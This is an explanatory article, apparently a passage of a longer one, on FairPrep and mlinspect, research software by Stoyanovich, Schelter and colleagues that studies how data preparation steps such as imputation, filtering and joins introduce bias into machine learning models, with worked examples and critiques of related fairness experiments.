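# FairPrep and mlinspect: Julia Stoyanovich's work on bias introduced by data preparation

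## The argument that data preparation introduces bias

FairPrep and mlinspect are research software for studying how data preparation affects the fairness of machine learning models. Sebastian Schelter, Yuxuan He, Jatin Khilnani and Julia Stoyanovich presented FairPrep in 2019 as a framework for controlled experiments on fairness methods. In 2021 Stefan Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter presented mlinspect, a library that checks a working Python program for steps that change the make-up of its data. Both systems grew out of the argument that a model may treat groups of people unequally because of how somebody joined, filtered and cleaned the data before training, in which case a researcher who examines only the training will not find the cause.

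Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University, directs its Center for Responsible AI, and served on New York City's task force examining its agencies' automated decision systems. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* reports that in February 2026 Stoyanovich was still telling officials from national statistical agencies that responsible AI begins with the data. Schelter worked at NYU and then at the University of Amsterdam when these papers came out. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for data management and machine learning, announced Schelter's appointment as a full professor there and at the Technische Universität Berlin from June 2024. Both work on data management, the study of how to store, combine and query data, which may be why they looked for unfairness in joins and filters.

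### What a pipeline does

A pipeline is the sequence of program steps that turns raw data into a trained and tested model. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The raw data are in two tables, one of application forms and one of past repayments. The program joins the tables by matching customer numbers and filters the result, perhaps keeping only applicants from one region. Many training algorithms cannot handle missing values, so the program fills in the answers that applicants left blank, a step called imputation. It then converts all the data to numbers, which is called encoding. For example, a column with the entries "employed", "self-employed" and "unemployed" becomes three columns of zeros and ones.

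All of these steps are data preparation (also called preprocessing in the papers). The program also sets some rows aside as a test set, trains the model on other rows, and then uses the test set to measure how good the predictions are. Python programmers commonly use the pandas library for the joins and filters and scikit-learn for most of the rest.

To say whether the result is fair, researchers compare protected groups, meaning people who share an attribute such as race, sex or age on which unfair treatment is a concern. One common measure is disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions for the unprivileged group divided by the rate for the privileged group. If the lender's model approves 20 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men, then

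disparate impact = (20/50) / (30/50) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67,

where 1 would mean equal rates. Disparate impact takes no account of who would in fact have repaid. The false negative rate does use the true outcomes:

false negative rate = actual positives that the model missed / all actual positives.

In medicine, the positives might be patients who go on to have serious complications, and a false negative is one the model failed to flag. A hospital that wants its model to work equally well for everyone could require equal false negative rates across groups.

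### Three kinds of bias

*Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Schelter and Stoyanovich, 2020) builds on the three kinds of bias in computer systems that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished in 1996. Pre-existing bias originates in society and usually reaches a model through the input data. Technical bias arises from the operation of the system itself and can amplify pre-existing bias. Emergent bias arises when people use the system. For example, if hiring managers trust a system that keeps recommending one kind of applicant, their choices feed back into the system and the workforce becomes less diverse over time.

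For Schelter and Stoyanovich, technical bias extends beyond data preparation to faults that appear after a model is deployed. For example, if one healthcare provider changes the format of its records, predictions for its patients can get worse. They focus on preparation because they believe that researchers have neglected it and that database specialists are well placed to deal with it.

Pre-existing bias is harder to identify, because people have to agree on what an undistorted world would look like. In *Responsible Data Management*, Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues (2022) compare data to a reflection of the world in a mirror. The reflection may look wrong because the mirror is warped, meaning that the measurements favour some people over others, or because the mirror is perfect and the world itself is unjust. Nobody can tell which by studying the reflection alone. Their example is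 the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, on which average scores differ between racial groups. An employer who thinks the scores mostly reflect family money and preparation courses will regard them as biased and correct for it, while one who thinks they measure ability will not. Further analysis of the scores cannot settle the disagreement.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that fairness researchers mostly begin with a fixed table that somebody else has prepared. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) complained that the field concentrates on the "last mile", meaning model training and deployment. Schelter, Guha and Grafberger (2024) made the same complaint five years later in *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines*, contrasting real applications, which combine and filter several raw inputs, with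 academic benchmarks that supply a static dataset.

These statements come from people with tools to offer, so an independent count is useful. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications on fair classification. They note that much of the field relies on the same few datasets, and they found that researchers widely exclude minorities when preparing them, either by deleting small groups or by combining them as "other". The motive is often convenience, since two groups are easier to compare than six. In 47 of the 280 experiments, the published material did not allow even an educated guess at which attributes the researchers had treated as protected. These findings support the premise but also correct it, because fairness researchers do prepare their data, and remove people in the process, but often do not report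 doing so.

The second premise is that preparation can change who is in the data and what the data record about them. Schelter and Stoyanovich therefore conclude that methods starting from a static dataset cannot address bias introduced during preparation, and that data scientists should catch this bias as close to its source as possible.

Specialists sort fairness interventions into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines a pre-processing method as one that modifies the training dataset before training. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports that 37.9% of the GitHub projects examined used such a method, while 44.8% intervened during training. The term "pre-processing" can mislead, because these methods ordinarily receive the table after the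 joins, filters and imputation have run. If a filter has removed an entire subgroup of women, resampling, the most common pre-processing method in those projects, can add copies of the remaining women until the shares look equal, but it cannot recover the missing subgroup. It will also balance the wrong groups if the gender column is wrong. If the program splits the data after filtering, the same people are missing from the test set, which may therefore not reveal the problem.

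The advice to look near the source is also practical. Encoding turns a readable table into a matrix of numbers, which makes it tedious to trace a suspicious entry back to a person. Programs also drop columns that the model will not use. Once the age column is gone, it is hard to check whether a later filter removed older people. Schelter observes in *Navigating Data Errors in Machine Learning Pipelines* that data errors typically begin in early stages and often become visible only in later ones.

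### Four constructed examples

Schelter and Stoyanovich support the second premise mainly with hypothetical examples. In the best-known one, a form offers "male" and "female" but lets people leave the question blank, and women do so more often than men. The program then replaces each blank with the most frequent value in the column. This method, called mode imputation, is a common setting in scikit-learn.

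In a hypothetical dataset of 50 women and 50 men, 10 women and 2 men leave gender blank. The column then holds 40 women, 48 men and 12 blanks. Filling the blanks with the most frequent value makes all 12 male, so the table records 60 men and 40 women.

| | Women | Men | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gender | 50 | 50 | – |
| As entered on the form | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| After mode imputation | 40 | 60 | 0 |

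After imputation, a sixth of the people recorded as men are women. This error affects measurement as well as training. The lender in the earlier example approves 20 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men, a disparate impact of 0.67. If the 10 women who left the question blank were all refused, the imputed data would show approvals for 20 of 40 women and 30 of 60 men. Both rates would be 50% and disparate impact would be exactly 1, although no decision had changed. This assumption is extreme, and under a milder one only part of the gap would be hidden.

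Better imputation does not remove every problem of this type. A method that predicts the missing value from the other columns can still only choose values that already appear in the data, so it will wrongly record a non-binary applicant as male or female. Such methods often choose only among the most frequent categories, and then they never assign anyone to a small group. Sometimes no value exists to fill in, as when a homeless person leaves the address field empty because they have no address.

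*Responsible Data Management* describes a similar case in which imputation harms older job seekers. They leave "years of experience" blank because they fear age discrimination. Imputation fills in a typical value, which is lower than their actual experience, so the system underestimates the salary they expect and matches them with jobs that pay too little.

Filtering data by location can change its mix of ages, incomes and races, even if the filter doesn't use those attributes, because they vary from place to place. A programmer might keep only one county or postcode simply to get a smaller sample. Stoyanovich and colleagues give the example of ZIP code 10065, on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side, where such a filter may alter the racial mix. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *mlinspect* with four rows of data, representing two people aged 60 and two aged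 20. One of the 20-year-olds lives in a different postcode from the other three people, so keeping only the shared postcode leaves two 60-year-olds and one 20-year-old.

A join can have the same effect. When a hospital's program matches patients' personal details to their clinical histories, it may discard anyone who has no history on file. Young people have had less time to fall ill, so they are more likely to be discarded, and the patients left in the joined table are older on average than the hospital's patients as a whole.

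The last example involves word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from large collections of text. A program might replace each surname with its embedding. Rare non-Western names may have no embedding because they hardly occurred in the text. If the program drops the rows without one, it removes people who belong to particular ethnic groups. If it keeps those rows, the model has less information about these people and may be less accurate for them.

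The four invented cases show that the mechanism is possible, and they do so more firmly than a statistical study would, since anyone can redo the sums. They don't show how often it occurs in working systems or how much damage it does. For the gender example to matter in practice, blanks must be unevenly spread between groups, the programmer must choose a careless way of filling them, and the resulting error must affect either the predictions or somebody's check on them. Schelter and colleagues found evidence of the first condition in Adult, a census dataset that fairness researchers use constantly, where native country is four times as likely to be missing for non-white people as for white people. Testing the other two conditions requires experiments. A shift in group shares also need not do any harm. If income predicts repayment in the same way for old and young people, a model trained on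 too few young people may still serve them well.

### Is there "no ambiguity" about fixing technical bias?

Schelter and Stoyanovich also claim that with technical bias there is "no ambiguity about whether a technical fix should be attempted". This is their claim most open to dispute. They contrast technical bias with pre-existing bias, where both the presence of bias and the validity of any attempt to correct it depend on a belief about how the world should be. If a system introduces bias, they argue, its builders should be able to measure it, find the cause, perhaps reduce it, and check whether the remedy worked.

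This seems right for the imputation example. The program recorded ten women as men, which is an error under any view of social justice. There is still a choice between keeping "unspecified" as its own category, dropping the column, and asking again, but hardly anyone would defend leaving the table as it is.

Filters differ in that they can change group shares for good reason. A hospital that builds a model for its maternity ward will rightly remove nearly all the men. A lender that operates in one county has good reason to train on that county, even if this changes the average age. Anyone can measure the change in group shares in both cases, but to call it bias one has to say what the shares should have been. The claim is that a fix is in order if the system introduces bias, and most of the ambiguity is in whether it does.

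Whether a filter distorts the data depends on the baseline, which need not be the data as they stood before the filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clinic's old referral rules favoured men, so that its raw table holds 70% men, and that a filter for recent patients brings the figure down to 50%. The filter has distorted the data by 20 percentage points if the baseline is the raw table, but has removed a distortion if the baseline is the people who live near the clinic. Choosing between these baselines means deciding whom the model should represent, which is the sort of value judgement that was supposed to belong to pre-existing bias. Stoyanovich and colleagues also do not treat matching the population as sufficient. They argue that a training set with 0.2% Native Americans is a problem even if that is their true share, because a model may ignore so small a group as outliers.

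Schelter and Stoyanovich offer a partial answer in the same paper, though it fits awkwardly with "no ambiguity". They reject the goal of "mechanically scrubbing data or algorithms of bias" and want tools that "expose the knobs of responsibility to data scientists", who would then weigh the trade-offs and decide. Stoyanovich and colleagues add that a person is always accountable for an automated decision. In her lecture slides *Taming technical bias*, Stoyanovich tells students to state their beliefs and assumptions explicitly. Accordingly, mlinspect users choose which groups to watch and how large a change triggers a warning.

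This position is sensible, and it concedes most of the objection. It also depends on a person having time to think, yet Schelter and Stoyanovich themselves expect that most data scientists will be too short of time to add tracing code to their programs by hand. Automated tools can do the measuring, such as reporting that a postcode filter cut the share of 20-year-olds from a half to a third, but somebody still has to know whether the model is meant for 20-year-olds.

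## FairPrep: controlled experiments on fairness methods

A researcher can test whether a preparation step affects fairness by preparing the same data in two ways, training the same kind of model on each version and comparing the predictions. The comparison means little if the rest of the experiment is faulty. In 2019 Schelter and colleagues read the code behind existing research on fairness interventions, found faults that cast doubt on some published results, and built FairPrep to stop other researchers from repeating those faults.

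They examined two pieces of software. The first was the code for *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), in which Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues ran four published fairness methods and several ordinary models on five datasets. The second was AIF360, an IBM toolkit with nine interventions and more than 70 measures of bias, which Bellamy, Dey and colleagues introduced in *AI Fairness 360* (2018).

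Friedler and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier researchers had each prepared the data differently. They advised others to report results for more than one way of preparing a dataset. They also found that fairness scores changed a good deal when they randomly split the same data into different training and test sets, and concluded that fairness interventions "might be more brittle than previously thought". Schelter and colleagues suspected that much of the brittleness came from how Friedler and colleagues had run the experiment.

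### Faults in the existing code

Most models have hyperparameters, which are settings the programmer chooses before training, such as the maximum number of tests in a row in a decision tree. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the best. A baseline model is an ordinary model to which the researcher adds a fairness intervention.

| Fault | Where it occurs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
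| Choosing hyperparameters on the test set | Friedler and colleagues | Scores look better than they would for new people |
| Handling missing values before splitting the data | Friedler and colleagues | Test records can influence the values used in training |
| Transforming features before splitting | Design of both | Test records can influence averages and ranges used in training |
| Leaving baseline models untuned | Friedler and colleagues | A badly fitted model can make a fairness method look erratic |
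| Leaving numbers on their original scales | Both | Some kinds of model fit poorly |
| Deleting incomplete records | Friedler and colleagues | Results may not hold for people who leave blanks |
| Not fixing random seeds | Friedler and colleagues (splits), AIF360 (training) | Nobody can repeat a run exactly |

Choosing settings on the test set is the most serious fault. One method that Friedler and colleagues tuned has a parameter that trades accuracy against fairness, and they tried 21 values. A third of German Credit, one of their datasets, makes a test set of about 333 people. If every value had a true accuracy of 70%, chance would typically move the measured accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on a test set that small. The best of the 21 would then score nearly 75% if the errors were independent. In practice the different settings make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller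 but not zero. The usual remedy is to choose the setting on a separate validation set and use the test set only once. Friedler and colleagues also reported results with default settings, which this fault doesn't affect.

Handling missing values before the test data is separated can also leak information. If a program fills in missing ages with the average for the whole table, the test records affect the training data. This leak cannot have distorted Friedler and colleagues' results, because their program deleted incomplete records, which doesn't use information from other rows. Schelter and colleagues acknowledge that early feature transformation was also harmless, since the existing code mostly encoded each record separately. But a programmer who later added averaging or scaling at the same stage could introduce a leak.

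Friedler and colleagues report removing 2,399 incomplete records from Adult, the census dataset. Bellamy and colleagues report using 45,222 of the 48,842 records in a larger version of the same data. Deleting incomplete records is convenient for a benchmark, but a bank still has to give a decision to an applicant who skipped a question.

Bellamy and colleagues used a proper validation set in their own evaluation. They split each dataset 25 times into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test records, and used the validation records to choose the cut-off for a favourable prediction. The criticism of AIF360 is therefore mostly that the toolkit makes it easy for users to make mistakes.

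### How FairPrep keeps the test set apart

Schelter and colleagues explain their design with the example of Ann, a data scientist at an online shop who wants a model to decide which payment options to offer customers. Her model is less accurate for middle-aged women, and she finds that women leave their age blank more often than men do. She wants to know whether a better way of filling in missing ages would help, and whether she needs a fairness intervention too.

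In ordinary code Ann would load the data and call one function after another, and she could look at the test records whenever she liked. With FairPrep, she writes the components, and the framework determines when they run and on which data. Programmers call this inversion of control. A run has three phases:

1. FairPrep splits the data and works on the training records. It can resample them, then deletes or fills in incomplete records, scales and encodes the features, applies a pre-processing intervention if Ann wants one, and trains a model. It repeats the preparation on the validation records, makes predictions, and can adjust these with a post-processing intervention. It does all this for each candidate model.
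2. FairPrep computes accuracy and fairness measures for every candidate on the training and validation records. A function that Ann has written picks the candidate with the trade-off she prefers.
3. FairPrep applies that model, together with its preparation steps, to the test set and reports the final measurements.

FairPrep fits each preparation step using only the training records. If the average age in those records is 41 and a user chooses to fill missing ages with the average, it also uses 41 for missing ages in the test set, even if the average there is different. FairPrep also passes the same random seed to all components and can measure results for incomplete records separately.

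This protects against accidents more than against determined misuse. Ann's own code fills in the missing test values, so she could still compute an average from the test records at that point, but she can no longer change her choice of model.

FairPrep starts from a single table. Schelter and colleagues left the earlier step of joining tables to a future extension. Their experiments use three standard benchmark datasets, although they had criticized fairness researchers for starting with data that someone else had assembled.

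### Does tuning make fairness results more stable?

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 people by sex and 20 other demographic and financial attributes, and the task is to predict whether each person is a good credit risk. Schelter and colleagues split it into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test records, using 16 random seeds. They trained decision trees and logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability. They ran each model with its default hyperparameters and again after tuning, which tried 12 combinations of settings for logistic regression and 72 for decision trees. In total, they did 1,344 runs.

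They combined these models with four interventions. The disparate impact remover edits people's attributes so that the groups' distributions match, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. Reweighing makes some training records count more than others:

weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) / share of people with both

If 20 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men repaid their loans, each woman who repaid gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.25 and each man who repaid gets 0.83. In the weighted data, repayment no longer depends on sex. The other two methods adjust finished predictions. Reject option classification favours the unprivileged group where the model is least certain, and calibrated equal odds changes some predictions to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

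In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made fairness scores vary less across splits. For the disparate impact metric, this happened with both the disparate impact remover and reweighing, for both kinds of model. Schelter and colleagues list examples only for these two methods, not for the methods that adjust predictions afterwards. They show the effect in scatter plots but do not quantify the reduction in variation.

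In the original paper's abstract, they suggest that the variability in earlier studies is "often an artifact" of missing tuning, and Schelter and colleagues repeat this in the abstract of a shorter version published in 2020. When discussing the results, they write more cautiously that the variability "might be" (original paper) or "may be" (shorter version) an artifact. The cautious wording is right for several reasons.

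Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce Friedler and colleagues' results directly, but they saw a similar level of variability in their own models with default settings. This shows that untuned models can be erratic, but it doesn't show that lack of tuning caused the original finding. The models may also have differed, since Schelter and colleagues trained logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, and its default settings may not behave like those of other training procedures.

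The datasets also differ in size. Friedler and colleagues analysed stability on Adult, with a test set of about 10,000 people, while the tuning experiment used German Credit, with test sets of 200. Suppose 60 of those 200 are women and a model treats both sexes exactly alike, predicting good credit for 70% of each. Chance alone would still spread disparate impact between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 in 95% of splits, and tuning can't remove this variation. Bellamy and colleagues likewise found that their fairness measurements were much less certain on German Credit than on larger datasets. Small samples can't explain much of the brittleness on Adult. Missing tuning might, but Schelter and colleagues did not compare tuned and untuned models on that dataset.

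Later research supports the view that tuning matters. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) found that less biased models tended to have stronger regularisation, a hyperparameter setting that discourages extreme weights. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) warn that fairness methods are so sensitive to hyperparameters and random seeds that comparing them under one setting can unfairly favour some methods.

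Insufficient tuning probably doesn't explain all of the instability. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2023) tested eight interventions on 13 datasets and describe their effects as often unstable across splits. Bagging, which combines many models trained on different samples of the data, reduced their standardised measure of volatility in disparate impact from 0.38 to 0.19 for pre-processing methods. The comparison without ensembles used basic decision trees, so the study doesn't show how much instability would remain after thorough tuning.

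### Unscaled numbers

The scaling experiment uses the Ricci dataset, which records the exam results of 118 firefighters and comes from a US Supreme Court case about racial discrimination in promotions. Schelter and colleagues tuned logistic regression and decision trees as before. In some runs they standardised the numeric columns, so that each had the same average and spread, and in others they left them unscaled.

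Over 216 runs, scaling made no difference to decision trees. A tree splits data by whether a number is above or below a cut-off, so rescaling the column only moves the cut-off. Logistic regression often did worse than random guessing on the unscaled data, with an accuracy below 50%.

Each test set holds about 24 people, so one person changes the result by about four percentage points. But repeated failures on this scale are hard to attribute to chance, especially since the task, predicting whether a firefighter's combined exam score reached 70, is easy. The more likely cause is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps and works poorly when one column has much larger numbers than another. Other ways of fitting logistic regression handle unscaled data better. The experiment is therefore a good reason to scale data before using stochastic gradient descent, but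 it does not show that Friedler and colleagues' models failed. Schelter and colleagues describe the problem as independent of fairness, and they left the experiment out of the 2020 version.

### Incomplete records

The experiment most relevant to the argument about data preparation uses the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Of the 32,561 records, 2,399 are missing a type of employer, an occupation or a native country. Schelter and colleagues either deleted these records, filled each blank with the most common value in its column (mode imputation), or used datawig, a library that trains a neural network to predict a missing value from the other columns. Over 530 runs, they used tuned models, with the disparate impact remover and reweighing as interventions, and compared white people (85% of the records) with everyone else.

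Native country is missing more often for some racial groups, and people with incomplete records also differ from the rest in marital status and income. Most people with complete records are married, whereas the most common status among people with incomplete records is "never married". Only 14% of people with incomplete records have a high income, compared with 24% of those with complete records.

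The models classified the incomplete records more accurately than the complete ones, even though some values in the incomplete records were guesses. Schelter and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of low earners among the incomplete records, since low earners are easier to classify. A program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right for 86% of the incomplete records and 76% of the complete ones. The high accuracy is therefore not evidence that the imputed values were correct. It is also a poor measure of errors on high earners, who make up only about 67 of the roughly 480 incomplete records in a test set.

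Mode imputation and datawig did not differ significantly in accuracy. Schelter and colleagues point out that the columns with missing values are highly skewed, which suits mode imputation. If nine in ten people come from the same country, filling in that country will usually be right. Filling in incomplete records with datawig instead of deleting them raised accuracy very slightly and had no significant effect on disparate impact. The gain in accuracy may come from adding easy cases to the test set.

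These findings are a null result and do not support the abstract, in which Schelter and colleagues claim to show that the choice of cleaning method "can impact the effectiveness" of fairness interventions. They ran no other experiment on cleaning methods, yet they repeated the claim in the 2020 version. The claim may still be true, and later researchers tested it on more datasets and more kinds of error.

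The null result is narrow. Incomplete records make up only 7% of the data, so any effect on them nearly disappears when measured over everybody. If 100 of the 1,000 non-white people in a test set have missing values, and better imputation raises their rate of favourable predictions by ten percentage points, the rate for all 1,000 rises by one point. Adult also can't test the example in which mode imputation records women as men, because it has no missing values for race or sex.

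Schelter and colleagues put more weight on a practical benefit of imputation, which is that a model can classify people it otherwise could not. This seems the best reason to keep incomplete records. If a lender's program drops applicants who left a question blank, a disparate impact of 1 among the remaining applicants does not help those it dropped.

### Replies and the state of the software

Neither group of criticised authors appears to have published a reply. The package page for Friedler and colleagues' code, *Fairness-aware machine learning*, explains how to run the benchmark but does not mention the criticism. IBM's closest response is a workshop paper, *Engineering Fair Machine Learning Pipelines*, whose authors accept that data splits and data preparation influence results. They propose splitting the data so that each part has similar shares of the protected groups, which should reduce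 some of the variation between splits.

AIF360 has since gained an interface that works with scikit-learn. Users can split the data first and then fit the encoding and scaling steps on the training records alone, which removes one source of error. Its *Getting Started* guide labels the older interface "legacy" and says all future development will go into the newer one. In *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that intervene during training, Han, Chi and colleagues still criticized researchers for preparing and splitting their data inconsistently.

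FairPrep seems to have stalled. The code is public, but seven years after the paper, the project's GitHub page still describes it as under active development, with a first release planned "soon". More generally, the adoption of fairness interventions in real applications is limited, according to *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025).

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, gave the name FairPrep to a different program, which benchmarks four pre-processing interventions on five datasets. Like the 2019 FairPrep, it is built on AIF360, but they do not cite the 2019 paper or compare ways of filling in missing values. They measured bias in the data before training any model, and found that reweighing raised disparate impact in the Adult dataset from 0.36 to 1 while the disparate impact remover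 left it unchanged. The remover edits attributes but not the recorded outcomes, so a measure computed from those outcomes cannot change, as Bellamy and colleagues had pointed out in 2018. Oldfield and colleagues instead take the unchanged value as a sign that the remover is too weak.

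## Larger experiments on data cleaning and fairness

FairPrep's null result on missing values came from a single dataset. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, including Stoyanovich and Schelter, examined the question on five datasets and evaluated 26,400 models. Their article, *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (2024), extends a 2023 conference paper of the same title.

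The five datasets are Adult; a newer set of Californian census records that other researchers proposed as a replacement for Adult; German Credit; a larger set of credit records; and the records of heart patients. Besides missing values, Guha and colleagues studied outliers, which are numbers unusually far from the rest of their column, and label errors, where the recorded outcome is wrong (for example, a borrower who repaid is listed as a defaulter).

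### Are errors more common in disadvantaged groups?

Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of the six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. This supports the first condition of the gender example, that missing values are unevenly spread. Outliers followed no consistent pattern, and the number found depended heavily on the detection rule. Cleanlab, a library for finding outcomes that look improbable given the other records, flagged records from the privileged group more often in most cases.

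Guha and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "poor data quality does not generally track demographic group membership", but in the body of the article they write more cautiously that their results neither support nor refute the idea. The cautious version is better, because missing values are the only errors that anyone can count with certainty. One of their outlier rules, for example, flags any number more than three standard deviations from the average, so it will flag a rich person's true income and overlook a false but ordinary one. If the rule overlooks more errors in one group than in another, the counts will misrepresent how the groups' data quality compares.

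### How often did cleaning change fairness?

Guha and colleagues trained models on repaired and unrepaired versions of the data for each combination of dataset, error, repair and model type. They replaced missing numbers and outliers with the column's mean, median or mode, and missing categories with the mode or a constant "dummy" value. They also reversed the labels that cleanlab flagged in the training data. They used logistic regression, nearest neighbours and boosted decision trees, and tuned all the models.

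They used three fairness measures, each a difference between two groups. In the lending example:

- Predictive parity compares the share of approved applicants who would repay.
- Equal opportunity compares the share of applicants who would repay whom the model approves. It is the same as comparing false negative rates.
- Demographic parity compares approval rates, as disparate impact does, but subtracts them instead of dividing.

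Each comparison uses 100 pairs of scores, from 20 random splits with five models each. Guha and colleagues applied paired t-tests at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are many tests. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a repair made the result significantly worse or better, with groups defined by one attribute. The remaining comparisons had no significant change.

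| Repair | Accuracy (worse / better) | Predictive parity (worse / better) | Equal opportunity (worse / better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 13% / 44% | 22% / 31% | 37% / 15% |
| Outliers | 48% / 22% | 24% / 15% | 49% / 4% |
| Label errors | 24% / 62% | 48% / 33% | 5% / 81% |

Filling in missing values worsened demographic parity in 36% of comparisons and improved it in 24%, while reversing labels worsened it in more than 75%.

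Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. That is true of their comparisons overall, but outlier repair accounts for 189 of the 318 comparisons on each fairness measure, because they tried three ways of detecting outliers and three ways of replacing them. Without outlier repair, the results for predictive parity and equal opportunity are almost even, with 75 worse and 73 better in total, and only demographic parity still worsens noticeably more often than it improves. Outlier repair also lowered accuracy in nearly half of the comparisons, so a data scientist who checked accuracy would often have rejected it.

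The counts also give a change of half a percentage point the same weight as a change of ten points, if both are significant. The 100 pairs of scores are not independent, since each group of five models shares the same training and test records. A t-test that ignores this will produce too many significant results, although the Bonferroni correction reduces that number.

The choice of groups can reverse a result. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two attributes, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 52% of comparisons and worsened it in 6%. It now improved equal opportunity slightly more often than it worsened it.

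They also asked whether choosing the repair carefully could avoid the harm. In 53 of 60 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, error and measure, at least one repair did not worsen fairness. In 30, at least one improved fairness, but only 17 had a repair that improved both fairness and accuracy. They identified these repairs from the test results, so a data scientist who has to choose before seeing the test set will do less well.

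For missing categorical values, filling in a dummy value was the most useful repair, improving fairness in 35 cases compared with 18 for the alternative. A dummy value lets the model use the fact that a value is missing. In the Californian data, for example, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them, and filling in the most common occupation would erase that information.

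### Three patterns of missing values

How much harm imputation does should depend on why values are missing, but real datasets seldom record the reason. So in *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), including Stoyanovich, started with complete data and deleted values. They ran 29,736 pipelines, with seven datasets, six types of model and 15 ways of handling missing values.

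They used three patterns of missing data that the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished in the 1970s. Their examples concern salaries on a job application. X is the complete data, X_obs is the observed part, and R records which values are missing.

- Missing completely at random: P(R | X) = P(R). An administrative error loses some salaries, whatever the applicant earns.
- Missing at random: P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). Applicants with little experience withhold their salary more often, and their experience is on the form.
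- Missing not at random: P(R | X) ≠ P(R | X_obs). Applicants with low salaries withhold them in the hope of a better offer, and nothing else on the form explains the gap.

The second name is confusing, because values that are "missing at random" can be missing mostly for one group. If women withhold their salaries more often than men and the form records sex, the missing salaries can still count as missing at random. The third pattern is the hardest to repair. Suppose four applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and the lowest earner leaves the question blank. Mean imputation fills the blank with the average of the other three, $40,000, which is twice that person's actual salary.

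When the training and test data shared any of the three patterns of missing values, with 30% of records incomplete, most methods kept the gap in true positive rates, the equal opportunity measure of fairness, close to that of a model trained on complete data. The main exception was BoostClean, which chooses repairs while it trains the model. It reduced a gap of about ten percentage points on census income data to nearly zero, but widened one on law school data from eight points to ten.

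These results weaken one part of the argument about data preparation, the claim that badly imputed values affect predictions. On German Credit, five methods differed widely in how evenly they imputed values for the two groups, yet all produced models with a gap of about two points. A model can often make up for a bad value by relying on other columns. But Arif Khan and colleagues never deleted the protected attributes, so they did not test what happens when a program records women as men.

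### When the pattern changes after training

A lender might train a model on paper records where clerks accidentally lost a few incomes, then switch to an online form where low earners skip the income question. Arif Khan and colleagues simulated such shifts by combining each pattern of missing values in the training data with each pattern in the test data, and by varying the share of incomplete records. They found that fairness was "highly sensitive" to these shifts, but that the shifts did not consistently improve or worsen it.

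The results were irregular, for example with MissForest, which predicts missing values using many decision trees. When training values were missing completely at random, MissForest preserved fairness if 30% of records were incomplete in both training and testing, but worsened it if the training share was 10% or 50%. When training values were missing at random, the opposite happened.

An unexplained reversal may be noise. The published article reports these results for only one dataset, on diabetes, with fewer than 1,000 people, and leaves the others to a longer version. If 40 women in the test set belong to the positive class, changing two predictions moves their true positive rate by five percentage points. Some findings were reassuring, as MissForest and two other methods kept fairness steady as more test values went missing. The practical warning holds even if the size of the effect is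 uncertain, because a fairness test run before deployment relies on the assumption that people will keep leaving the same questions blank.

### Removing one step at a time

Evidence from outside Stoyanovich and Schelter's circle comes from Iowa State University. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, collected 37 pipelines, mostly from the data science site Kaggle, and measured 69 preparation steps. They removed one step, retrained the model, and compared its predictions for the same test people with those of the original. Encoding can't be removed, so they swapped it for another kind. Their simplest score is

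effect of a step = net share of the unprivileged group that gains a favourable prediction − the same share for the privileged group.

In one German Credit pipeline, 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men lost a prediction of good credit because of a step that keeps only the most predictive columns. This step favoured women by 2.5 percentage points. Together, the pipeline's two preparation steps made the model almost even between men and women, whereas it favoured men by 11.7 points without them.

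Steps that created new columns or resampled the data tended to have large effects, while putting numbers on a common scale usually had little. One program that predicted who survived the *Titanic* extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names, which produced a large difference between the sexes. Resampling to balance the outcomes increased bias in three of four datasets, although people often recommend it as a remedy. The same step could also have opposite effects in different pipelines. Standardising the columns of German Credit favoured one sex with a random forest and the other with nearest neighbours.

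Biswas and Rajan also tested a filter of the kind that worries Stoyanovich and Schelter. A pipeline for Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, drops people screened more than 30 days before or after their arrest, which removes a larger share of men than women. The filter changed every fairness score by less than 0.005, which Biswas and Rajan take as confirmation that it does not cause unfairness. But they name race as the protected attribute for Compas, so the scores do not seem to measure whether the filter affects men and women differently.

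### Delete or fill in?

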